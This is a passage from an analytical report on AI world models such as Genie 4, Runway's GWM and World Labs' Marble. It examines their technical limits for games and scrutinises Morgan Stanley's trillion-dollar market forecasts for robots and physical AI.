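- Nine frames cover only 0.9 seconds, so the model loses anything that stays out of view for longer. Players could get rid of an enemy by looking at the floor for a second, or move to another part of the map by looking at the sky.
- Enemies were often fuzzy, and fights with them did the wrong amount of damage.
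- The health counter was unreliable.
- The picture froze when the player took the elevator at the end of the level, because the testers had stopped recording there.
- When Microsoft opened the demo to the public, players noticed a delay between their actions and the response.

Microsoft described the demo as research and did not intend it to reproduce the original game fully. The testers recorded *Quake II*, which a studio had already built with an engine, so the demo shows only that a model can imitate part of a finished game. To make a new game this way, a studio would need a model that can generate worlds nobody has built, as Genie does.

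### Longer sessions, simple controls

Genie 3's visual memory of about a minute is more than 60 times as long as the *Quake II* model's. In January 2026 Google opened Genie 3 to subscribers as Project Genie, which limited each session to one minute, so reporters described Genie 4's two minutes as double the length. The research version of Genie 3 could already run for a few minutes, and 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) specifies that the comparison is with the public version.

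Players also couldn't do much in Project Genie. Piotr Poniatowski, an analyst at mBank, noted that they couldn't crouch, climb, dodge or shoot, and called it a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator", according to Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google's Project Genie isn't an industry killer* (2026). Parker-Holder and Fruchter had acknowledged this limit when they introduced Genie 3. Typed commands could change the weather or add a character, but the player's own range of actions remained narrow.

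Newer systems give users more control. 虎嗅网 describes a Genie 4 test in which a user added wings to a mouse in a suit partway through a scene and could steer the character with the keyboard. In September 2026, Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* presented a model that accepts typed actions for any character, such as a sword slash, and lets players assign frequent ones to keys. The model runs at the same resolution and frame rate as Genie 3. But besides showing a convincing slash, a game has to determine whether the sword hit and how much damage it did.

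Runway's sessions have no preset length. An August article in 钛媒体 says the same of LingBot-World 2.0, from a company in China's Ant Group, and World Labs says users can interact with its RTFM model forever without losing the world. But a model can generate pictures indefinitely without keeping the world in them consistent. The 钛媒体 article also says that generated game worlds stay consistent for only a few minutes, respond too slowly and look much worse than big-budget games.

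Even Google's own Genie 4 footage contains mistakes, according to viewers whose comments Popular AI collected. A second castle appears during a dragon flight, a square tower becomes round within about 11 seconds, and a motorcyclist gets a helmet that the prompt had ruled out. These observations aren't a controlled test, and the clips don't show how a longer session would go because Google had shortened them.

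### How drift adds up

Small error rates matter because a game has so many frames. Suppose each frame has a 0.1 percent chance of an error that the model doesn't correct, such as an extra tower. The chance that n frames in a row are all free of such errors is

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

A model that gets 99.9 percent of its frames right would produce a minute without an error only about a quarter of the time. A minute at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames, and 0.999 to the power 1,440 is about 0.24.

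| Session | Frames | Chance of a clean session at 0.1% error per frame | Chance at 0.01% error per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 240 | 79% | 98% |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 24% | 87% |
| 10 minutes | 14,400 | Less than 0.0001% | 24% |
| 1 hour | 86,400 | Practically zero | 0.02% |

If errors become ten times rarer, a session can run ten times longer with the same reliability. To have a 90 percent chance of running for an hour without an uncorrected error, a model could make only about one such error per 820,000 frames.

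This calculation assumes that the chance of an error in one frame doesn't depend on the other frames, but in practice it does. Tiny flaws feed into later frames, so errors may become more likely as a session goes on, which would make long clean sessions rarer than in the table. Errors may also cluster in difficult scenes, which would make clean sessions more common. If half of all one-minute sessions had an error rate of 0.2 percent and the other half had none, the average would still be 0.1 percent, but 53 percent of sessions would be clean.

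Memory lets a model correct its errors. If earlier frames allowed it to fix nine errors in ten, the uncorrected rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. But the model can correct errors only in places it still has in memory, and memory can also preserve mistakes. Once the extra tower is in the stored frames, a model with a good memory will keep drawing it.

With explicit 3D geometry, as in Marble, the computer draws the walls from stored data, so they are no longer part of the calculation. The scene may start with an extra tower, but a designer can delete it before anyone plays. Stored geometry doesn't keep track of a health counter or an enemy who has walked out of view.

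### Six obstacles to selling a generated game

Morgan Stanley's games analysts, whose framework Wallstreetcn credits to Matt Cost, named six obstacles: computing cost, latency, meta-systems, determinism, memory and updates.

The cost of running generated games looks like an engineering problem, since cheaper chips and smaller models would reduce it. A conventional game usually runs on the player's own machine, so an extra hour of play costs the publisher little or nothing. A generated game currently needs an expensive chip on a server. If that chip rents for $2 an hour and serves one player, someone who plays for 100 hours costs the publisher $200, far more than the price of a typical game.

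Latency is a harder problem. At 10 frames a second, a new picture appears every 100 milliseconds, compared with about every 17 at 60 frames a second. A faster model would reduce that delay, but the player's input would still have to reach the server and the picture would have to come back. A film service can send pictures in advance, but a game's next picture depends on what the player does. A model small enough to run on the player's own machine would avoid the round trip to the server, so latency doesn't appear to be a limit of the method either.

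Meta-systems are things like scores, inventories and quests. If a player pays real money for a sword, the sword has to be there the next day. Genie 4 has trouble even displaying such information. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, the model often produces legible text only when that text is in the original description of the world.

Microsoft Research Asia's *MaaG* describes a way to prevent addition errors when an image model draws a game's score. The researchers made a simple game in which a block moves sideways and the score rises by one for each new building that appears as it passes. A small network decides whether the player has earned a point. Ordinary software does the addition, and the image model receives the new score and draws it. The addition is always right, though the network could still award a point by mistake.

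MaaG also stores a map of every place the player has visited, which the model uses to draw the next frame. This made both the score and the scenery more consistent in the researchers' simple two-dimensional games. It can fail in repetitive places, probably including hotel corridors, where the system has trouble matching the current view to the right part of the map. Memory and meta-systems therefore both seem to be solvable engineering problems, as long as developers keep some of the information outside the image model.

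A deterministic game always gives the same result for the same input. Naavik, a games-industry publication, argues that rules define a game more than its world does, and that players invest time because their actions have predictable outcomes. Raymond James analyst Andrew Marok told clients that developers make games deterministic for "structural, not cosmetic" reasons, Sherwood News reported.

Developers can make a neural network deterministic by fixing its random numbers, so that identical inputs give identical pictures. But players also need the same rules to hold when the pictures differ, so that a jump reaches the same height in a cave as on a roof. A game engine can apply one jump rule everywhere, while a model that predicts pictures can only learn to approximate it. More training could make the approximation very good, but in a competitive game a jump that falls short once in a thousand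 attempts could decide a match.

Updates are difficult for the same reason. To make a rifle weaker, a developer using an engine can change its damage from 30 to 25 and leave everything else alone. A picture-predicting model has no damage number to change. The studio would have to train it on new recordings, then check that the training hadn't also changed the shotgun. Runway lets users write "laws" for a world, such as how gravity works and what characters can do. A written law is much easier to change, but the model may not follow it exactly.

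Determinism and updates therefore look like inherent problems for a model that works only by predicting pictures. Developers can avoid them by putting the rules back into ordinary software, as MaaG does with the score. A game built this way needs a stored map, an inventory and fixed rules, which together make up most of an engine. The world model would mainly draw the pictures, which is valuable but a smaller job than replacing the engine.

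### Absorbed or displaced

The analysts considered two long-term outcomes, in which established game companies either absorb AI into their tools or are displaced by something new. Investors seemed to fear displacement when Google released Project Genie on 29 January 2026. *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model* (Kachwala, 2026) reported that by the next afternoon Take-Two, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*, had fallen 10 percent, Roblox more than 12 percent and the engine maker Unity 21 percent. *Video Game Stocks Fall After Google Announces AI World-Generation Tool* (Peters) gave closing falls of 7.93 percent for Take-Two and 13.17 percent for Roblox. *Numerous video game company share prices dropped following Google's Project Genie* (Video Games Chronicle) reported that Unity's fall later reached 35 percent.

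It made some sense for Unity to fall furthest, since it sells what Genie might replace. But the falls are evidence of investors' fears rather than of Genie's abilities. Sherwood News noted that other AI announcements had recently caused similar falls in industries as different as business software and trucking, and that expensive memory chips were already hurting makers of gaming hardware. A Verge column copied by techyes says share prices rose again in the following days, though Sherwood News was still describing repeated falls in February.

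The companies replied that Genie was no substitute for their products. Take-Two's president, Karl Slatoff, said that "Genie is not a game engine" and compared it to interactive video. Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, told investors that world models would give creators inspiration and assets but would not replace engines. Both had an obvious interest in saying so, though Genie's one-minute sessions and missing controls supported their claim. Bromberg also announced an AI tool that would let developers create entire casual games from written instructions, so Unity was already trying to build the technology into its own products.

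Roblox has gone furthest in that direction. In February it released a test version of a tool that generates working objects, such as a drivable car with moving wheels. In July it announced Build, which creates games with AI and was due to reach phones later in the year, according to Washenko's *Roblox will offer AI-generated game creation on mobile later this year* (2026). More than 500,000 people have tried Build and published over 70,000 games with it, according to PlayGround.ru's *Roblox хвастается "взрывом контента" благодаря ИИ*. In November Roblox began testing a tool that assembles game locations from a description or picture, as Игромания reported in *Создавать игры в Roblox станет проще с ИИ-инструментами* (2026).

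More than 80 percent of Roblox's top 100 games by hours played used AI to speed up their creation in October (Takahashi, 2026, *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI*). This is good evidence that an established company can absorb AI, but weak evidence about world models, because a developer who asks a chatbot to fix some code is also using AI to speed up creation. The 70,000 new games may also have very few players, since making games easier to build doesn't make people want to play them.

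Many players dislike AI in games, an obstacle missing from the analysts' list of six. In December 2025 the publisher Running With Scissors cancelled a planned game after people objected to AI-generated graphics in its trailer, Sherwood News reported. The same month, the Indie Game Awards took back its top prize from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because the game had launched with some AI-generated textures. *A massive AI experiment is playing out in video games* (Bradley Olson, 2026) describes Roblox as an exception. A studio whose players object to a few AI-generated textures would have a hard time selling them a game drawn entirely by AI.

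Morgan Stanley's later work on games also points towards absorption. PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley Says Gaming Could Score $22 Billion With AI* reports that the bank expected smaller development teams and faster improvements after release. The bank thought the biggest winners might be companies that control distribution, data and players' attention, a description that fits Roblox better than a start-up with an impressive model.

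World models are easier to adopt for the work that comes before a finished product. Google suggests using Genie 4 to plan film shots and make early game prototypes, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026). A director trying out camera angles doesn't need an inventory or a jump that works the same way every time, and can ignore an extra tower in the scene. This fits Morgan Stanley's expectation that digital content would come first, but it makes the world model a tool for filmmakers and game developers, and audiences may never see its output.

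A product unlike a conventional game could still displace conventional games. Microsoft's researchers found it fun to make enemies vanish by looking at the floor, and people might enjoy unpredictable worlds for their own sake. Such a product wouldn't need to solve the problems with determinism or updates if it took up enough of people's free time that they played fewer conventional games.

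## What the trillion-dollar figures measure

The fourth premise is that the market will be worth trillions of dollars and that world models will earn a large part of it. The published figures that people can cite for this premise range from $5 trillion to $100 trillion, and most come from Morgan Stanley. They measure different things, and none is an estimate for world models.

### One company, five amounts

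Suppose a company rents cup-washing robots to restaurants. A million restaurants could use one, and each would pay $20,000 a year, so the TAM is $20 billion. The company has 10,000 customers, so its yearly sales are $200 million. It spent $100 million a year for five years on its factory, a cumulative investment of $500 million. Investors, who hope it will grow, value it at $3 billion. It pays other companies $120 million a year for motors, cameras and electricity, so its contribution to GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, is the remaining $80 million.

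All five amounts are correct, and the largest is 250 times the smallest. The period each figure covers also matters, because a careless headline writer could use either annual or total sales. If a market grows by the same percentage each year, from $100 billion a year to $25 trillion a year over 25 years, its total sales come to about $126 trillion.

*Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) defines a TAM more strictly than most people do, counting only the revenue a company could earn "while creating shareholder value". If restaurants will pay only $20,000 a year for a robot that costs $30,000 a year to provide, their spending isn't part of the TAM.

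### What each figure counts

| Figure | What it counts | Kind of amount |
|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | Humanoid robots sold in 2050 | Yearly sales |
| $12 trillion | Extra spending on Chinese industry over ten years | Cumulative investment |
| $25 trillion | All robot hardware sold in 2050 | Yearly sales |
| $40 trillion | The work of 4 billion people at $10,000 each | Yearly cost of labor |
| $60 trillion | Activity that physical AI "touches" | TAM |
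| $100 trillion | All industries that deal with physical things | Size of the customers' industries |

The $5 trillion figure comes from Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025). The bank expected just over a billion humanoids to be in use by 2050, about 930 million of them in commercial and industrial jobs and 80 million in homes. OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* puts the figure more exactly at $4.7 trillion in annual revenue, roughly twice the current sales of the world's 20 largest carmakers. The bank's page is inconsistent about whether the total includes supply chains and repairs.

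A later Morgan Stanley report valued the humanoid market at $7.5 trillion, according to 陳, writing for the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. The increase may come entirely from a higher assumed price. The later report used $75,000 per robot in 2050, while the earlier one used $50,000 for rich countries. Dividing each total by its price gives about 100 million robots a year. This is only a rough calculation because the bank expected prices as low as $15,000 in poorer countries. Raising the price increases the estimate if sales stay the same, but fewer people would buy a robot that cost 50% more.

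The $25 trillion covers every kind of robot, including drones and self-driving cars. Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley's Heavyweight Robotics Yearbook (Part One)* (2025) puts the total at about $100 billion in 2025, rising to $500 billion in 2030, $9 trillion in 2040 and $25 trillion in 2050. 陳 divides the $25 trillion into $7.5 trillion for humanoids, $5.6 trillion for self-driving cars, $5 trillion for service robots, $4.7 trillion for drones and other aircraft, and $2.2 trillion for home and industrial robots. World models aren't listed separately, so their makers' income would have to be either part of these sums or additional to them. Some of the $25 trillion would also replace other spending, since a family that buys a self-driving car in 2050 will usually buy it instead of an ordinary one.

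The bank's $25 trillion forecast depends on buyers moving from small drones and household robots to humanoids and self-driving cars. The bank expects the number of robots sold each year to rise 58-fold, from 24 million to 1.4 billion, while sales in dollars rise 250-fold. The average price therefore has to more than quadruple, from about $4,200 to about $17,900. Since the bank also expects humanoids to become much cheaper, the average can rise only if people buy a larger share of the more expensive kinds of robot. If they bought a billion cheap drones and few humanoids, sales would fall far short of the forecast.

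The $12 trillion is extra investment in Chinese industry over a decade, an average of $1.2 trillion a year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley's $12 Trillion Physical AI Bet on China's Factories* (2026) reports that more than half would go toward refitting existing factories. The bank's economists expect little benefit before 2028, when they forecast a productivity gain of about 0.3 percentage points. Adding the $12 trillion to the robot forecast would count some of the money twice, because a factory's spending on robots is also the robot maker's revenue.

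Robotics and Automation News quotes the $60 trillion figure from *The Humanoid 100*, a 2025 Morgan Stanley report. The bank wrote that putting AI into physical machines "touches a $60 trillion TAM, global GDP, and the meaning of work". That claim is very loose, because a technology can affect $60 trillion of activity without anyone paying $60 trillion for it. The bank's own forecast of humanoid sales in 2050 is about a twelfth of that amount.

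The $100 trillion figure is even looser. Rev Lebaredian, an NVIDIA vice president, used it in TED's *How AI robots learn just like babies* (2024) for all the industries that deal with physical things, from transport to making medicines. NVIDIA's chief executive also wrote of transforming "$100 Trillion of Industry" in the company's annual letter (NVIDIA, 2025). The figure is the size of the industries NVIDIA wants as customers. Lebaredian put the whole IT industry at $2 trillion to $5 trillion a year, which is a better guide to what those customers pay for computing. If world models alone earned $10 trillion a year, they would be two to five times as big as the entire IT industry by his estimate.

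Morgan Stanley has equally large figures for AI that does no physical work. In *30万亿知识工作、30万亿消费市场*, 鲍 reports that another of the bank's teams valued the world's knowledge work at $20 trillion to $30 trillion and the consumer spending that companies could still digitize at about $30 trillion. The team based its estimate of corporate AI spending on the early history of cloud computing, which accounted for 4 percent of IT budgets in 2014. It estimated that companies would spend about $800 billion on AI in 2027, or 3 to 4 percent of the value of knowledge work. The total addressable markets for LLMs and world models are both enormous, so their size gives an investor very little basis for choosing between them.

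### Where $10 trillion appears

None of this supports a $10 trillion figure for the world-model market. Ted Pick's forecast of AI capital spending is closest in size, but he gave it in November, more than seven months after the press accounts of Jonas's report. 钛媒体 reports that Pick compared the forecast with the S&P 500's market value of about $70 trillion. That compares ten years of spending with the value of companies at a single point in time.

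Morgan Stanley's robot forecast passes $10 trillion on the way to $25 trillion, as any forecast that ends at $25 trillion must. The average growth rate, with sales in billions of dollars, is

(25,000 / 100)^(1/25) − 1 ≈ 0.247

or about 25 percent a year. The year in which sales pass $10 trillion depends on the route.

| Route to $25 trillion in 2050 | Growth in the last stretch | Sales pass $10 trillion |
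|---|---|---|
| Steady growth from $100 billion in 2025 | 25% a year | About 2046 |
| $2.7 trillion in 2035, then steady growth | 16% a year | About 2044 |
| $9 trillion in 2040, then steady growth | 11% a year | About 2041 |

The last row follows the path that Wallstreetcn gives. The $2.7 trillion in the middle row is an assumption, a little above the $2.1 trillion that the same path implies for 2035. Growth from $2.7 trillion to $25 trillion in 15 years is 16 percent a year, so the wait for $10 trillion is

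ln(10 / 2.7) / ln(1.16) ≈ 8.8 years

Someone may have read the $10 trillion figure off a chart like this, though that is a guess. Even then, it would be a figure for robots in the 2040s.

### The labor that robots could replace

Jonas's best argument for such large numbers is the size of the market for human work. According to Maliarenko's *$25 trillion in revenue*, Jonas multiplies about 4 billion workers by $10,000 each to get $40 trillion, or roughly a third of the world's output.

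The attraction is that employers already pay for the work, and many would switch to a machine that did it for less. Suppose a humanoid lasts five years and can do one average worker's job. At the 2024 price of about $200,000, it costs $40,000 a year before electricity and repairs, so it makes sense only where wages are high. At $50,000, it costs $10,000 a year, the same as Jonas's average worker. At $15,000, it costs $3,000 a year and saves its owner $7,000, or more if it also works nights. Demand could stay low for years and then rise very quickly once a robot's annual cost fell below wages, provided the robots could do the work.

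Robot makers would earn only part of what employers save in wages. If $15,000 humanoids took over a quarter of the world's work, employers would save $10 trillion a year in wages and spend about $3 trillion a year on robots. The other $7 trillion would go to the employers, their customers or whoever serviced the robots. Cheaper robots could take over more work, but each one would add less to sales.

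The $25 trillion for robot hardware looks high because it equals 63 percent of Jonas's own $40 trillion total for labor. Wages will presumably rise by 2050, though. If the world's labor bill grew by 3 percent a year, it would reach about $84 trillion, and robot hardware would equal 30 percent of it. The comparison isn't exact, because not all robots replace paid workers (a self-driving family car replaces an unpaid driver). It still means that the forecast requires robots to do a large part of the world's work without becoming very cheap.

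### What share would go to world models

Even if Morgan Stanley is right about robots, most of the money will pay for motors, batteries, metal and assembly. The table shows what the makers of world models would receive if their income equaled 1, 5 or 15 percent of the hardware sales Wallstreetcn reported. These percentages are assumptions.

| Assumed share | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | Income passes $1 trillion |
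|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | $90 billion | $250 billion | After 2050 |
| 5% | $25 billion | $450 billion | $1.25 trillion | About 2048 |
| 15% | $75 billion | $1.35 trillion | $3.75 trillion | About 2039 |

To earn $10 trillion in 2050, world models would have to bring in 40 percent as much as hardware sales, or $20,000 for a $50,000 robot.

The share will depend heavily on how companies use the models. Suppose a robot maker pays $50 million for a world model to generate training data, then sells a million robots at $50,000 each. The model cost $50 per robot, or 0.1 percent of the price. The technology is least ready for planning a robot's movements, but if each robot has to run the model all day to do this, the supplier can charge for every robot, perhaps every month, and a 5 percent share becomes much more plausible.

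Competition could reduce the share further, and world models could earn their makers very little even if they become essential to the whole industry. NVIDIA has spent years developing software for robots and cars, but Fortune (2026) describes its strategy as supplying the "picks and shovels", and its Alpamayo models for self-driving cars are open. A company that sells chips can afford to give models away, because customers need chips to run them. Google and Waymo share a parent company, so Waymo could succeed without buying a world model from an outside supplier.

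There are reasons to expect a larger share. The $25 trillion covers only hardware, and Wallstreetcn adds that software, maintenance and supply-chain revenue could multiply the total. If one company's world model were much better than the rest, robot makers would have to pay whatever it charged. But 陳 writes that Morgan Stanley saw much more potential for growth in component makers than in makers of complete robots, with demand for the computing chips inside robots rising 40,000-fold.

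### How often anything grows this fast

Mauboussin and Callahan work for Counterpoint Global, a team in Morgan Stanley's investment management business. They recommend starting any forecast from a base rate (how often similar things have happened before) and then adjusting the forecast as evidence comes in.

In 2025, OpenAI projected that its sales would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108 percent a year. Mauboussin and Callahan compared this projection with nearly 18,900 five-year periods between 1950 and 2024 in which a US public company started with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales, adjusted for inflation. Those companies grew by 7 percent a year on average, and none grew as fast as OpenAI projected. Oracle expected its cloud business to grow from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years, about 75 percent a year. No company that started with $10 billion or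 more in sales had grown that fast over five years either.

Robots would not have to grow nearly as fast as that. Among companies that started with $8 billion to $12 billion, growth averaged 5.7 percent a year with a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so 25 percent a year is two standard deviations above the average, which some companies achieve. The forecast requires 38 percent a year up to 2030, which is more than three standard deviations above the average and much rarer.

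That growth rate is hard to sustain from such a large base. As Mauboussin and Callahan point out, a company with $1 billion in sales can double in a year much more easily than one with $100 billion, and robot sales start at $100 billion. The forecast covers five consecutive five-year periods. If the market had a 50 percent chance of meeting its target in each period, given that it had met the one before, it would have only a 3 percent chance of meeting all five. In the year before sales reach $9 trillion, they would have to grow by about $2.3 trillion, roughly the current combined annual sales of the 20 largest carmakers.

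These base rates are too harsh in one respect, because they describe companies rather than whole markets. New firms' sales add to a market's total, so a young market can grow faster than any of its older firms. A fairer test would use the histories of markets such as cars, computers and mobile phones. It would also have to include markets that people confidently expected but that never appeared, which are much harder to find in the records.

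A new technology can also beat its base rate. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while the telephone took 75 years. OpenAI's sales grew by about 250 percent in 2025, well ahead of the average pace it needed. But people could try ChatGPT on a phone or computer they already owned, whereas humanoids would have to be manufactured before they could reach that many users.

Building the 1.4 billion robots that Morgan Stanley expects companies to sell in 2050 would take a lot of factories. The bank estimates that those robots will need 27 billion motors, 260 times as many as in 2025, and 1,450 times as much battery capacity. Mauboussin and Callahan cite a database of 16,000 large projects collected by Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer. Of those projects, 47.9 percent came in on budget, 8.5 percent came in on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent did both and also delivered the expected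 benefits. Robot factories may do better, since a company can build the same factory many times, and modular projects tend to go more smoothly than unique ones.

### Jonas's earlier forecasts

Jonas has been right before about a valuation that sounded improbable. In 2020 he suggested that SpaceX could be worth $175 billion, largely because of its Starlink satellite internet business. By December 2025, Maliarenko writes, the company was reportedly preparing a share sale that could value it at up to $800 billion, more than four times Jonas's figure.

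This is weak evidence for the robot forecast. A company's value depends on investors' hopes as well as its sales, whereas Jonas's $25 trillion is a forecast of sales. The example was also selected because it showed a surprising forecast by Jonas coming true in Barron's, the newspaper whose report Maliarenko summarizes. Surprising forecasts that fail are usually forgotten. Judging his record fairly would require scoring every long-range forecast he made in a given year.

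In Morgan Stanley's 2025 article, he expected fairly slow adoption of humanoids until the mid-2030s, and OODA Loop reports that the bank expected only 13 million in use by 2035. To pass a billion by 2050, the number would have to grow by about 34 percent a year for 15 years. Almost 99 percent of the increase would come after 2035, so humanoid sales in 2030 would be weak evidence for or against the forecast. The bank's forecast of $500 billion for all robot hardware in 2030 is a much better early test.

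### What investors have paid so far

In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in AMD shares. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, reported that World Labs had raised about $1 billion and that AMD expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year, if regulators approved. An October article in 钛媒体, labelled as AI-generated, says that World Labs was valued at about $5.4 billion in February and has never published its revenue. If that valuation is right, the company's price rose by about half in seven months.

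AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Including the investment, the valuation was about $4.5 billion. Hawley (2026) noted in *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion to Build Machines* that the company had no product or revenue and, by its own account, expected neither in the near term. Before the deal closed, Fortune (2025) wrote that such a high valuation for a company without revenue had increased worries about an AI bubble.

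Buyers could pay either price without expecting a $10 trillion market. If world models earned $10 trillion in 2045, World Labs took 5 percent of that, and investors valued it at three times its sales, the company would be worth $1.5 trillion. An investor who wants a return of 15 percent a year could pay about $105 billion today if that outcome were certain. AMD is paying $8.2 billion, which would make sense with only an 8 percent chance of that outcome, even if World Labs were worthless otherwise. The inputs to this scenario are all assumptions, but moderate changes to them would still leave the price far below what an investor confident in the $10 trillion market would pay.

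AMD may not be counting on sales of world models. Oreskovic explains that World Labs should help AMD design chips for new uses of AI and compete with NVIDIA. AMD had also invested in World Labs twice before, as its *Investing in World Labs* describes, so it knew the company well before buying it. If the team helps AMD sell more chips, the purchase can pay off even if Marble earns almost nothing.

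Still, the money makes success more likely, because a company with a billion dollars can work on a hard problem for years without customers. Investors put more than $6.4 billion into physical AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to 钛媒体. But some investors are also suppliers, such as NVIDIA, which owns a stake in AMI Labs. When a start-up spends a chipmaker's investment on that chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's sales rise before anyone has bought a world model.

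### Robots and robotaxis in use

In the bank's podcast around the start of December, Jonas forecast that deployments of self-driving cars, self-driving trucks and sidewalk robots in the United States and China would rise five- to tenfold in 2027. This is his most useful forecast for checking his judgement soon, although 24/7 Wall St. reports only the multiple and not the starting number.

Waymo had 4,488 cars in November, so fivefold to tenfold growth would bring its fleet to between 22,000 and 45,000 by the end of 2027. If we also assume that each new car costs $100,000, the larger increase would be worth about $4 billion, less than a thousandth of the $5.6 trillion that Morgan Stanley expects self-driving cars to bring in by 2050. Tenfold annual growth is possible from a small base, but it can't last long, because six years of it would give Waymo 4.5 billion cars.

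The number of highly automated cars in China will be a later test of Morgan Stanley's forecasts. According to 陳, the bank expects 1.5 million on the country's roads in 2030 and more than 160 million in 2050, about a quarter of the world's total.

Jonas left humanoids out of the 2027 forecast. According to 24/7 Wall St., he thinks their price and productivity are not yet vastly better than a human worker's, and that robot arms and conveyors in American factories are a nearer opportunity. Factories can often keep parts in fixed positions, so some of these machines will hardly need to predict anything. Humanoids working in unfamiliar places would need a world model much more. Humanoids also make up $7.5 trillion of the $25 trillion forecast for 2050. Without them, the forecast falls to $17.5 trillion, and a 5 percent share for world models falls from $1.25 trillion to $875 billion.
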